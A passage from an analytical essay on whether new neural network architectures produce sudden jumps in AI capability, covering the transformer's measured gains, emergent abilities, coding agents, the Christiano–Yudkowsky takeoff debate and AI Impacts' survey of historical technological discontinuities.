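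- GPT, from June 2018, was OpenAI's first transformer language model. OpenAI trained it on books and then adjusted the whole network for each task.
- BERT, from October 2018, was a Google transformer that learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides.

"BERT: Pre-training of Deep Bidirectional Transformers for Language Understanding" reports average scores of 71.0 for a system that used ELMo, 75.1 for GPT, 79.6 for the smaller BERT and 82.1 for the larger one. These averages exclude one problematic task. The move from LSTMs, which the ELMo system used, to transformers coincided with a rise of up to 11 points.

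But all three methods relied on pretraining with large amounts of unlabelled text, which was itself a recent change for these tasks. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, who developed GPT, tested how much the transformer and the pretraining each mattered. Their model averaged 74.7 on their set of tasks with both, 69.1 with pretraining but an LSTM in place of the transformer, and 59.9 with the transformer but no pretraining.

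Pretraining therefore added 14.8 points and the architecture added 5.6. The second number is less certain because the LSTM had one layer and the transformer had twelve, so the networks differed in more than the use of attention. There was also no test of an LSTM without pretraining, so we can't tell whether pretraining helps transformers more than it helps LSTMs.

BERT's further gains also had several causes. The smaller version scored 4.5 points higher than GPT with about the same number of parameters, but it also used context from both directions and trained on about four times as much text. The larger version had three times as many parameters as the smaller one and scored another 2.5 points higher.

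GLUE's record is too short to show whether it contained a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. The benchmark was only two months old when GPT appeared, so there was no earlier trend to measure against. It also didn't stay useful long enough to establish a later one. By mid-2019 several systems had passed the estimated human score of 87.1, and Hernandez and Brown put the benchmark's useful life at nine months.

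### Two years of algorithmic progress

Individual records depend heavily on who entered a benchmark and when. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyses many models together to try to reduce this problem. The estimate that training efficiency had improved 22,000-fold comes from this study.

They collected the perplexities of more than 400 models on WikiText-103 and two smaller datasets. They also had the publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data for about 230 of these models. Of those, 103 were transformers, and the other 127 were mostly LSTMs and other recurrent networks.

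Ho and colleagues then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and data become more effective every year. In this version, two models with the same size and training data can have different losses because one is newer. To measure the transformer's contribution, they multiplied the predicted loss by an extra factor whenever a model was a transformer:

$$L_{\text{transformer}} = s \times L_{\text{other}}$$

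The best fit was $s = 0.954$, so a transformer's loss was 4.6% lower than that of another network with the same parameters, data and date. At $10^{25}$ operations, this corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2×, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3× to 45.7×.

On a logarithmic scale, the 7× gain is about 20% of the total gain from algorithms over nine years, or nearly two years of algorithmic progress. The formula already accounts for steady improvement over time, so these two years come on top of the trend, and no waiting time has to be subtracted.

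The jump is smaller if one also counts the growth in compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, while the compute in use doubled about every six. Together, they multiply effective compute by about 11 each year. At that rate, a 7.2× gain equals about ten months of progress. The transformer therefore looks like a large advance in algorithms but only a small departure from the overall trend in performance.

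Ho and colleagues also looked for a lasting change in the rate of algorithmic progress. They split the period at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared the rates before and after each split. Progress was always faster after the split, usually only slightly, but the difference was very pronounced for 2017. They concluded there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up.

The 2017 result is weak evidence that the transformer steepened the trend. The transformer paper appeared only in June of that year, and the earliest GPT-type transformer in Ho and colleagues' data is Baevski and Auli's, from September 2018. If the new architecture had caused the change, splitting the data at the start of 2018 or 2019 should show it at least as clearly. But the data before 2017 are sparse, and Ho and colleagues warn that their test could easily miss a moderate change.

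### Why later work cites a gain of 60×

The size of the transformer's gain varies between accounts of the same research. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues revised their estimate from 7.2× to 9.6× in the December 2024 NeurIPS version of their paper, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.3× to 34.5×. But Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho and colleagues attributed a 60× gain to the change from LSTMs to transformers.

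The larger number probably comes from Hernandez and Brown. Both versions of Ho and colleagues' paper quote Hernandez and Brown's 61× result as an example of a compute-equivalent gain, and Hernandez and Brown round it to 60×. That result compares a transformer with a translation system from 2014, so it includes three years of other improvements and does not estimate the same thing as the 7.2× and 9.6× figures. Hernandez and Brown's figure for the transformer against GNMT, a much more recent LSTM system, is 9×, which agrees well with both.

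This matters because Gundlach and colleagues compare the 60× with their own estimate of 77× at 2017 levels of compute, and the two seem to agree. With the correct figure, the two estimates differ roughly tenfold. One likely reason is that Ho and colleagues gave transformers and other networks the same scaling exponents. Their estimated gain hardly grows with compute, from 6.6× at $10^{22}$ operations to 7.2× at $10^{25}$, while the controlled experiments imply that it grows much more.

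Ho and colleagues tested formulas with different kinds of exponents, including some that changed over time, and found that they predicted the data about equally well. The historical records are therefore too noisy to rule out a steeper curve for transformers, but any such advantage was not obvious in the scores people published at the time.

### From a modest step to a turning point

By 2020 the transformer looked much more important than it had in 2017, mainly because of the growth in scale. OpenAI trained GPT-3, announced in May 2020, with about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, some 14,000 times as many as the big translation transformer used three years earlier. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write passable articles from a few examples in its input, without further training for each task.

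The architecture itself caused some of this growth in compute. A transformer does not have to process its training text in order, so developers could spread training across many chips, and training time soon fell from days to minutes.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the same research, dates an acceleration in compute scaling to around 2018. The statistical analysis counts that extra compute separately from algorithms. For example, Ho and colleagues attributed about 80% of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and Baevski and Auli's transformer to more parameters and about 20% to better algorithms. They acknowledge that the two-year estimate could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute effectively.

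It is hard to tell how much of the later growth was due to the transformer. Developers also had better chips and more money, and they might have found ways to scale up other networks. But if larger LSTMs would have brought much smaller returns, companies would have had less reason to pay for them. In that case, the transformer could have caused a trend break in spending without much of a jump in performance when it appeared.

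Efficiency is easiest to measure at levels of performance that the old method could reach. Hernandez and Brown argue that this leaves out the largest gains, because a new method can do things for which the old one would need an impractical amount of compute. They think new capabilities account for more algorithmic progress than measured efficiency gains do. On this view, a ninefold efficiency gain in translation is weak evidence of how much compute an LSTM would have needed to match GPT-3.

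The transformer showed some early signs of being useful beyond translation. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced it, also applied it to parsing, which means working out a sentence's grammatical structure, with very little tuning. The transformer scored 92.7 when it could learn from extra text, compared with 92.1 for the best earlier system that used such text. Other methods had already reached 93.3, so the result suggested that the transformer was flexible but didn't set a record, and nobody could have predicted GPT-3 from it.

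The public noticed later still, when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nearly five and a half years after the transformer paper. In the first three of those years, researchers found that transformers were good language models, combined them with pretraining and made them thousands of times larger. In the remaining two and a half years, they scaled the models further and also changed post-training. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions, over those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

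ChatGPT then made such a model available through a free, simple chat page. Public use of language models jumped within weeks, although the architecture was old by the field's standards and researchers had been using models built on it for years. The breakthrough dates to 2022 if measured by public attention, and to between 2018 and 2020 if measured by training compute. The 2017 scores showed only a better translation system that took less compute to train.

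## How a small gain in loss can become a large gain in ability

The transformer's first gains in loss were modest, and the abilities that made it famous came years later. But a modest gain in loss can also change what a model can do abruptly, because on many tasks an answer is useless until every part is right. A model can get steadily better at predicting text for a long time and still fail such a task, then pass it after one more small improvement.

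### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent of each other. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If its reliability per step rises to 99.5%, it succeeds 61% of the time. In general, with $n$ steps and an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step,

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

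Halving the per-step error rate doubles the length of task the model can finish half the time, here from 69 steps to 138. How much a test score rises depends on how long the test's tasks are.

| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Going from 99% to 99.5% adds 24 points on the 100-step task but only five on the 10-step task and less than one on the 1,000-step task. Someone who tested only very short or very long tasks would see little improvement.

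Something similar happens when a task needs several skills. To fix a bug in a program, a model has to find the right file, work out the cause, write the change and test it. If it manages three of these steps 95% of the time and the fourth only 5% of the time, it succeeds about 4% of the time. Raising the weak skill to 95% would increase its success rate to 81%, while perfecting the other three would increase it only to 5%.

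The probability that a model produces one exact answer is $e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its total loss on that answer in nats. For an answer of 100 tokens, halving the average loss from 0.01 to 0.005 nats per token raises this probability from 37% to 61%. But Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that pretraining loss is an average over every kind of text, not the loss on one answer.

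On the scaling curve for modern transformers, a new architecture with a tenfold compute-equivalent gain would remove about 19% of the reducible loss. If errors per step fell in the same proportion, from 1% to 0.81%, success on the 100-step task would rise from 37% to 44%, which is useful but hardly a breakthrough. A modest gain in loss can produce a dramatic gain in ability only if errors in the relevant skill fall much faster than the average loss. This is possible because most of the text over which the loss is averaged has nothing to do with any particular skill.

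Some real mistakes can also be corrected, and mistakes are not independent of one another. A model that corrects half its errors does as well as one that makes half as many, even if it predicts text no better. If errors are concentrated in a few hard tasks, the overall success rate rises more gradually than the formula implies.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which larger models had an ability that smaller ones lacked. Scores typically stayed close to chance while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose well above it. GPT-3 models began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at about 2 × 10²² training operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than chance, while those trained with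 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

The threshold for a given task could vary between models. Google's LaMDA, also a transformer, needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before it could do the same arithmetic. The curves also had few points, and neighbouring models could differ tenfold in compute, so some of the rises might have looked smoother with more models in between.

Wei and colleagues knew that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual improvement. They checked six of the tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They didn't think the scoring fully explained emergence, because emergence also occurred on simple classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

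In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that emergent abilities might be a mirage caused by the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style overview, summarises their argument that scores counting each answer as right or wrong show sharp jumps, while the probabilities of individual tokens follow a smooth and predictable curve. Similarly, in the 100-step task, errors fall smoothly while the success rate rises sharply. This helps forecasters, who can extrapolate the smooth quantity, but it matters less to users, because a program with one fatal mistake still doesn't run.

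Du and colleagues, at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, then plotted ability against loss instead of size or compute. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested versions saved throughout training on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in two languages), every model performed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

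To address the objection about metrics, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave to the correct choice on the two exams. This probability can rise by any small amount, but it also showed a threshold. A second continuous measure, the Brier score, improved earlier. It is the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. However, a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. On a question with four choices, picking one at random with complete confidence scores 1.5 on average, while assigning 25% to each choice scores 0.75, and neither method requires any knowledge.

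I read these results as evidence that abilities have real thresholds, but not that they appear suddenly. Scores began to improve once loss fell below 2.2, and they climbed gradually from there.

Sharper changes happen during training runs. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at using earlier text to improve its later predictions, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The researchers measured this in nats, so right-or-wrong scoring can't be the cause. But in a run of 15 trillion tokens, the change would come within the first 0.04% of training, long before the model's release.

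The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. For example, in some experiments, training runs that differ only in their random starting point fall into two separate groups, so the average over many runs can rise gradually with scale even though individual models differ sharply.

### Predicting thresholds in advance

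Researchers are much better at predicting loss than at predicting abilities. Scaling curves for loss hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, according to Wei and colleagues. Yet *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) still agrees with a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear or when.

Developers usually forecast a large model's performance from that of smaller models. This is difficult for the tasks that matter here. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that models score above chance on some benchmarks only at large compute budgets, and when all the small models score at chance, developers have no trend to extrapolate.

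Partial credit can make gains in ability easier to forecast. Suppose errors per step have fallen from 4% to 2% to 1% over three generations of models. Success on the 100-step task has then risen from 2% to 13% to 37%. Those success rates are hard to extrapolate, but the error rate has halved with each generation, and another halving would raise success to 61%. This method works only if the forecaster knows what the steps are and can score them separately. Du and colleagues' exam results suggest that on some tasks even the probability of the right answer gives little warning of a coming gain.

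OpenAI links a loss of about 0.76 to its first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The summary doesn't specify which capabilities, and without that detail the forecast would be hard to prove wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's scale.

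So forecasts of thresholds don't yet have a reliable track record. To test one properly, a developer would have to name the tasks, the pass mark and the expected loss before training the model.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss had equal ability, but they kept the text, tokeniser and architecture fixed and tested models straight from pretraining. Post-training breaks this relationship. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to OpenAI's published losses by comparing loss with capability in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which uses many benchmarks of its own, so the table also gives Epoch AI's public scores.

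| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal ECI | Epoch AI's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's scale and 18 higher on Epoch AI's. Before reasoning models, scores normally rose 6 points a year, so even the smaller gap would have taken three years. OpenAI took eleven months, with o1 and other models in between. Faisal reports the same pattern in Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

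The models probably have the same pretraining loss because they share a base model. AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models* infers that OpenAI makes its reasoning models by further training an existing base model, partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. If so, the comparison measures how much ability post-training added.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that pretraining provides knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness (the software that connects the model to tools and keeps it working on a task) lets the model apply it. A new architecture could greatly improve pretraining, but users might not see the full benefit until developers had adapted post-training and the harness.

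GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored about ten points lower. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Mowshowitz draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's history, in which almost all the progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

### Coding agents in November 2025

Small improvements can also push a model past a threshold of usefulness that doesn't appear on any benchmark. One example comes from coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct programs with little supervision. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had improved incrementally in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", after which many harder coding problems suddenly became solvable. Willison dates this change to November 2025 and elsewhere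 names GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released that month.

Other programmers Willison quotes had the same impression. The writer and former software executive Paul Ford said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suddenly got much better in November. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

The benchmarks show nothing so dramatic. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.1 scored 149.6 and Opus 4.5 scored 150.0, no better than GPT-5 three months earlier. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did raise the overall record by about three points in November. Opus 4.5 also scored three points higher than Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released eight weeks earlier. That gain came about three weeks sooner than the current trend of 14 points a year would predict, a difference well within the margin of error. On SWE-bench Verified,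 a set of real software repairs, Willison lists Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's new coding model within two percentage points of each other.

The time it takes to delegate work could explain the difference. Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand, while instructing an agent and checking its work takes 20. If the agent fails, the programmer still has to spend 60 minutes doing the job by hand. Delegation then saves time on average only if the agent succeeds more than a third of the time. At a 37% success rate it saves an average of 2.2 minutes, which few people would notice. At 61% it saves 16.6 minutes, about 7.5 times as much, even though the success rate has not doubled.

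These accounts have weaknesses as evidence. They are impressions from people who follow AI closely and read each other's work. The harnesses were also changing. OpenAI trained its new coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to condense its earlier work when it ran out of room in its context, so it could continue long tasks. For some users, removing that one obstacle may have been the important change. None of the accounts credits a new architecture.

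### What a new architecture would add

More compute can carry a model across the same thresholds. Wei and colleagues give the example of Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suggested that this might be because its architecture reads text in only one direction, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same one-directional design and about eight times as much compute, so GPT-3's failure was due to its scale rather than its architecture.

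If architecture matters only through loss, a better one makes models cross each threshold sooner. This could still surprise outsiders. They get some warning when a company wants ten times as much compute, because it has to obtain chips and electricity, but they may get no warning of a new idea.

A sudden gain could also push a model past several thresholds at once. Suppose ten notable abilities would otherwise appear at even intervals each year. At the recent growth in effective compute of about 50× a year, a tenfold gain equals seven months of progress, so about six of those abilities would arrive in the first model to use the new design. A twofold gain would bring only about two. Developers can get the same effect by training a much larger model, as Google did when it scaled PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

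A new architecture may also change which abilities a model has at a given loss. Du and colleagues compared only models of one design, so their results can't rule this out. Wei and colleagues suggest that the number of layers a network needs to solve a problem may grow at least in proportion to the number of sequential reasoning steps. Recurrent depth could supply the extra steps without extra parameters, though reasoning models already get some of this benefit by writing out their reasoning.

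Early research on instruction-following contains a hint of such an effect. One group found that training on instructions reduced the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at about 68 billion. Soon afterwards, another group got it to work in smaller transformers called T5, which have separate parts for reading the input and writing the output. The groups' training methods may also have differed, so the architecture may not explain the different results.

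The most plausible case is a design that fixes a specific weakness. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on something much earlier in a long document, and a new architecture cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 nats to 1. The average loss falls by only 0.02 nats. On the fitted curve for modern transformers, extended to the largest known training run, that is a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.2×, or ten weeks of progress at recent rates. A forecaster who watched only the average would expect little change, but the model might suddenly be able to do most of the job of people who work with long documents.

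## Why architectural gains have tended to merge into smooth trends

Most of the new architectures that developers have adopted so far have not visibly changed the trend in AI capability, partly because of the way new designs replace old ones. A design that fixed a specific weakness could still surprise forecasters.

### Adoption at parity

New technologies usually take over only once they are slightly better than the ones they replace, and an established architecture has also had years of tuning.

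Suppose the old design scores 100 and improves by 3 points a year, while the new one scores 80 and improves by 8. The new design catches up after four years, when both score 112. The record is always the better of the two scores, so it rises faster from then on but doesn't jump. If switching is expensive and developers wait for a 5-point lead, they switch a year later and the record jumps by 5 points, which is 20 months of progress at the old rate. The larger the lead developers wait for, the larger the jump.

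AI Impacts applies similar reasoning to the idea that software could cause a jump because it is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse, so few people hurry to install it. Copying may amplify a jump that has some other cause, but the group finds it hard to see how copying could create one. Large existing data centres might shorten the delay in adoption, but the new software would still replace something only slightly worse.

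The transformer only partly fits this account. It set no record in next-word prediction for fifteen months, while recurrent networks kept improving, but it beat the tuned translation systems in the paper that introduced it.

The account fails when a new technology can't compete until late in its development, as with the first transatlantic aeroplanes. Intercontinental missiles are a more extreme case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed, and it has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Grace estimates that even this minimum speed was hundreds of years ahead of the trend in the late 1950s, so the first missile to make the crossing was bound to cause a jump. But Grace adds that anyone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted it. An architecture that was useful only above a certain scale might cause a similar jump, and developers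 would have some warning if they had measured how its small versions improved.

### Blended designs

New architectures also tend to develop one component at a time. Attention began as an addition to recurrent translation networks around 2014, three years before the transformer. An LSTM with mixture-of-experts layers had the best single-network translation scores in January 2017, and developers later added these layers to transformers.

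Since 2025, a form of recurrence called linear attention has been coming back. Standard attention stores information about every earlier token, so long texts take a lot of memory and slow the model down. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it with each token, much as an LSTM does, but chips can train it in parallel. A fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a long text, so several developers use linear attention in most layers and standard attention in the rest.

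Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2025, has three linear layers for every standard one. Only the standard layers need storage that grows with the text, so the hybrid cuts that storage by up to 75%. Moonshot AI reported that the model wrote text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. Kimi Linear is also a mixture-of-experts model and uses 3 billion of its 48 billion parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from February 2026, has the same three-to-one ratio, and its largest open-weight version at release used 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token.

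The effect on training efficiency was much smaller. In Moonshot AI's scaling experiments, Kimi Linear had a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.16× over a model with only standard attention. If effective compute grows 50× a year, that is two weeks of progress.

Blending lets developers change a design gradually. They can convert a quarter of the layers, then half, and stop when quality starts to drop. But even a gradual change in design may change performance abruptly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described the history of the transformer as a lot like taking the LSTM out of an LSTM with attention. This seemingly small change allowed parallel training and probably gave the network a steeper scaling curve.

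### Many gains at once

Even gains that arrive suddenly can add up to a smooth curve if there are enough of them. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency of all kinds improves tenfold each year. If that came entirely from gains of 1.2×, the size that Amodei says companies often find, it would take about 13 gains a year. If they arrived at random, the yearly total would typically fall between 5× and 19×, which is uneven but still recognisably a trend. If all the progress came instead from tenfold breakthroughs, averaging one a year, 37% of years would have none and 26% would have at least two.

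Averaging smooths the trend only if no single gain dominates, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the change from LSTMs to transformers did. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that other improvements to the core learning algorithm have added maybe 10× since 2018, or about a third a year. The record could still be fairly smooth, because developers gained most of the transformer's advantage over several years, as they paid for larger training runs.

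### Christiano's case for continuity

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives the best-known argument that AI progress will be continuous. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly less intelligent one, which would already transform the world.

Competition also tends to make progress smoother. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was probably worthwhile for some developer to raise half as much to train an AI that could only transform the economy, because that developer would earn enormous profits during those six months.

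Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, but he doesn't expect slow progress. In the definition he and Yudkowsky later argued over, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or 4%.

He also doubts that a missing insight, or "secret sauce", separates present AI from general intelligence. He thinks successful AI applications have depended relatively little on key insights. And if some property made AI far more useful, designers would build in a crude version as early as possible, even if that made the AI somewhat slower or more expensive.

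### Yudkowsky's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay section by section in September 2021 and then debated it with Christiano. MIRI published the conversations. Its summary describes a disagreement about whether AGI technology already exists and only needs steady scaling, or nobody yet knows how to build it.

Yudkowsky accepts that every breakthrough has predecessors, but he denies that a predecessor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. The Wright brothers' prototypes before the 1903 Flyer did not fly under power. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

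Yudkowsky's clearest example is a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction has almost died out after 10,000 generations. In a reactor of nearly identical design where the average is 1.001, the number of neutrons has grown about 22,000-fold. An AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold. Yudkowsky thinks Christiano treats smooth output as the default without showing why it should be.

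Yudkowsky considers human evolution the most important case. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will try to make every model useful. Yudkowsky thinks this reply misses what the example shows about possible designs, which is that at least one small change can bring enormous generality. A fairly small genetic change turned a brain adapted to chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals into one that could build nuclear plants. Different incentives might lead AI along another path, but he sees no reason to assume they will.

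Yudkowsky also disputes that developers will explore every promising path. Christiano argues that nobody could spend $1 billion on the key route to AGI before others had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky answers that important technologies often begin as odd prototypes at the edge of a large field. Companies were investing billions in software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat a top professional at the board game Go in 2016, but no comparable team with as much computing power was trying to build such a system.

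Christiano agrees that this happens where little effort has been invested. He describes AlphaGo as the result of a large laboratory entering a contest that individual programmers had led, and he expects such opportunities to disappear as spending on AI grows. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how thoroughly a well-funded industry with many competitors searches for good designs, which also depends on how hard those designs are to find.

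Yudkowsky's reactor and evolution examples show that small changes can have huge effects, but they provide little evidence about how often this happens or whether a change of neural architecture is likely to have one. Christiano's argument is about what usually happens under competition, so a few exceptions don't refute it. But it gives little reason to rule out a sudden jump from a design that most competitors have dismissed.

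### What the transformer shows

Yudkowsky and Christiano treated the transformer as a test of whether a new architecture could cause a sudden jump. Yudkowsky asked whether adding transformers to graphs of loss against model size would make the curves jump in an interesting way, and Christiano answered "not really". He thought transformers helped significantly on the tasks of the time, but not hugely compared with making models larger. He acknowledged that he had only one such graph in mind.

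A few days later he proposed a more exact standard. He would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than quadrupling spending on compute, and he expected that threshold to fall as the field grew. He then looked at the original translation results, read them as a gain of about 100× in German and 10× in French, and accepted this as evidence against his view. The size of the gain is uncertain, since different comparisons within the same paper give anything from no gain to more than 300×. But even the more careful ninefold estimate from Hernandez and Brown is well above his fourfold threshold.

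Christiano forecast that later innovations would be smaller. Yudkowsky expected more gains as large as the transformer's and thought AGI would take at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for different evidence of a jump. Christiano would choose a measure that many people were already trying to improve, such as translation quality, and compare the new method with the best existing system. If the new method matched that system with a tenth of the training compute, he would count it as serious evidence against his view. Yudkowsky would be less surprised by a new method whose results the old one couldn't match even with ten times the compute, because he expects old techniques to stop improving. He also warned that a breakthrough might barely improve scores on existing benchmarks and then scale much faster on tasks that few people had thought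 to measure.

Later that year, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play per game. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, would falsify Christiano's view as applied to modern AI, because DeepMind had worked hard on the same kind of system. By Christiano's standard, how strongly the example counts against his view depends on how hard others had been trying to build programs that could learn those games from so little play.

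They discussed another marker, which has since been resolved. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before the world economy was growing at a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky thought that order of events would fit his picture better. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

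World growth was still far below 7%, so the marker slightly favours Yudkowsky. He had put the chance of such a proof before the end of the world at 40% to 65%, so the two forecasts differed by a factor of two at most. The marker also tested whether economic effects would come before striking abilities, which is a separate question from whether an architecture would cause a jump.

### The historical survey

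AI Impacts examined 38 trends to find out how often technologies jump. It chose many of them because someone had suggested that they contained a discontinuity, and it had offered rewards for such suggestions in 2015. Ten events were robustly more than a hundred years ahead of trend, and another five were between ten and a hundred years ahead. Dozens more departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too unclear to make this remarkable.

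The ten largest jumps include the Pyramid of Djoser and the Paris Gun of 1918. The pyramid was 62.5 metres tall, while no earlier structure in the data exceeded 13 metres. The gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. It was inaccurate and did little military damage, and Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building.

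Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for other trends, counting discontinuities of all sizes and doubtful ones. Four of the ten largest events involved the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Fifteen trends had at least one sharp, lasting change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity.

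Grace acknowledges that much of the data is unreliable and that extrapolating a trend takes judgement. Most of the discontinuities date from after 1800, perhaps only because later records are better. She would not be surprised if the list of robust events changed by one or two, but would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

Only two of the trends, computer chess and image recognition, concerned AI, and neither had a substantial discontinuity. Grace found progress in chess so smooth that a program four years ahead of trend stood out. In image recognition, AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, which measured error as the share of images for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4% without extra training data. That is almost four years of progress at the earlier rate,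 which is based on only two data points, and puts AlexNet about three years ahead of schedule.

Over the next three years the winning error rate fell to 3.6%, an average drop of about 4 points a year, up from 2.4. AlexNet therefore looks like a modest step followed by faster progress. But even if a result falls exactly on trend, the old methods might not have been able to reach it. A long smooth curve may combine several technologies, each taking over as improvements to the previous one were running out.

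### From bridges to software

In the AI Impacts survey, large robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of each trend but contributed 14% of all the progress. The share of progress is probably the better base rate for AI, because the field advances so much in a few years. Both figures are more likely too high than too low for technology in general, since AI Impacts went looking for jumps. Neither figure includes jumps equal to three or four years of progress at the usual rate, which would still be large for AI.

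Rob Bensinger of MIRI raised a more basic objection during the 2021 conversations. He argued that whether some undiscovered algorithm can reason as well as a human scientist is a fact about computation, and that we can learn almost nothing about it from the lengths of bridges. Carl Shulman, another participant, answered that history shows how concentrated valuable ideas tend to be. Thousands of people have searched for improvements in many fields, including computer science, and have rarely found one that dwarfed all the others.

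Shulman's answer justifies some initial scepticism about a huge jump. But it can't rule out that a particular algorithm would cause one, and bridges and ships are poor guides to how quickly software can change. The few examples from machine learning are more relevant. The transformer was less than two years ahead of trend on most measures, and AlexNet was about three years ahead.

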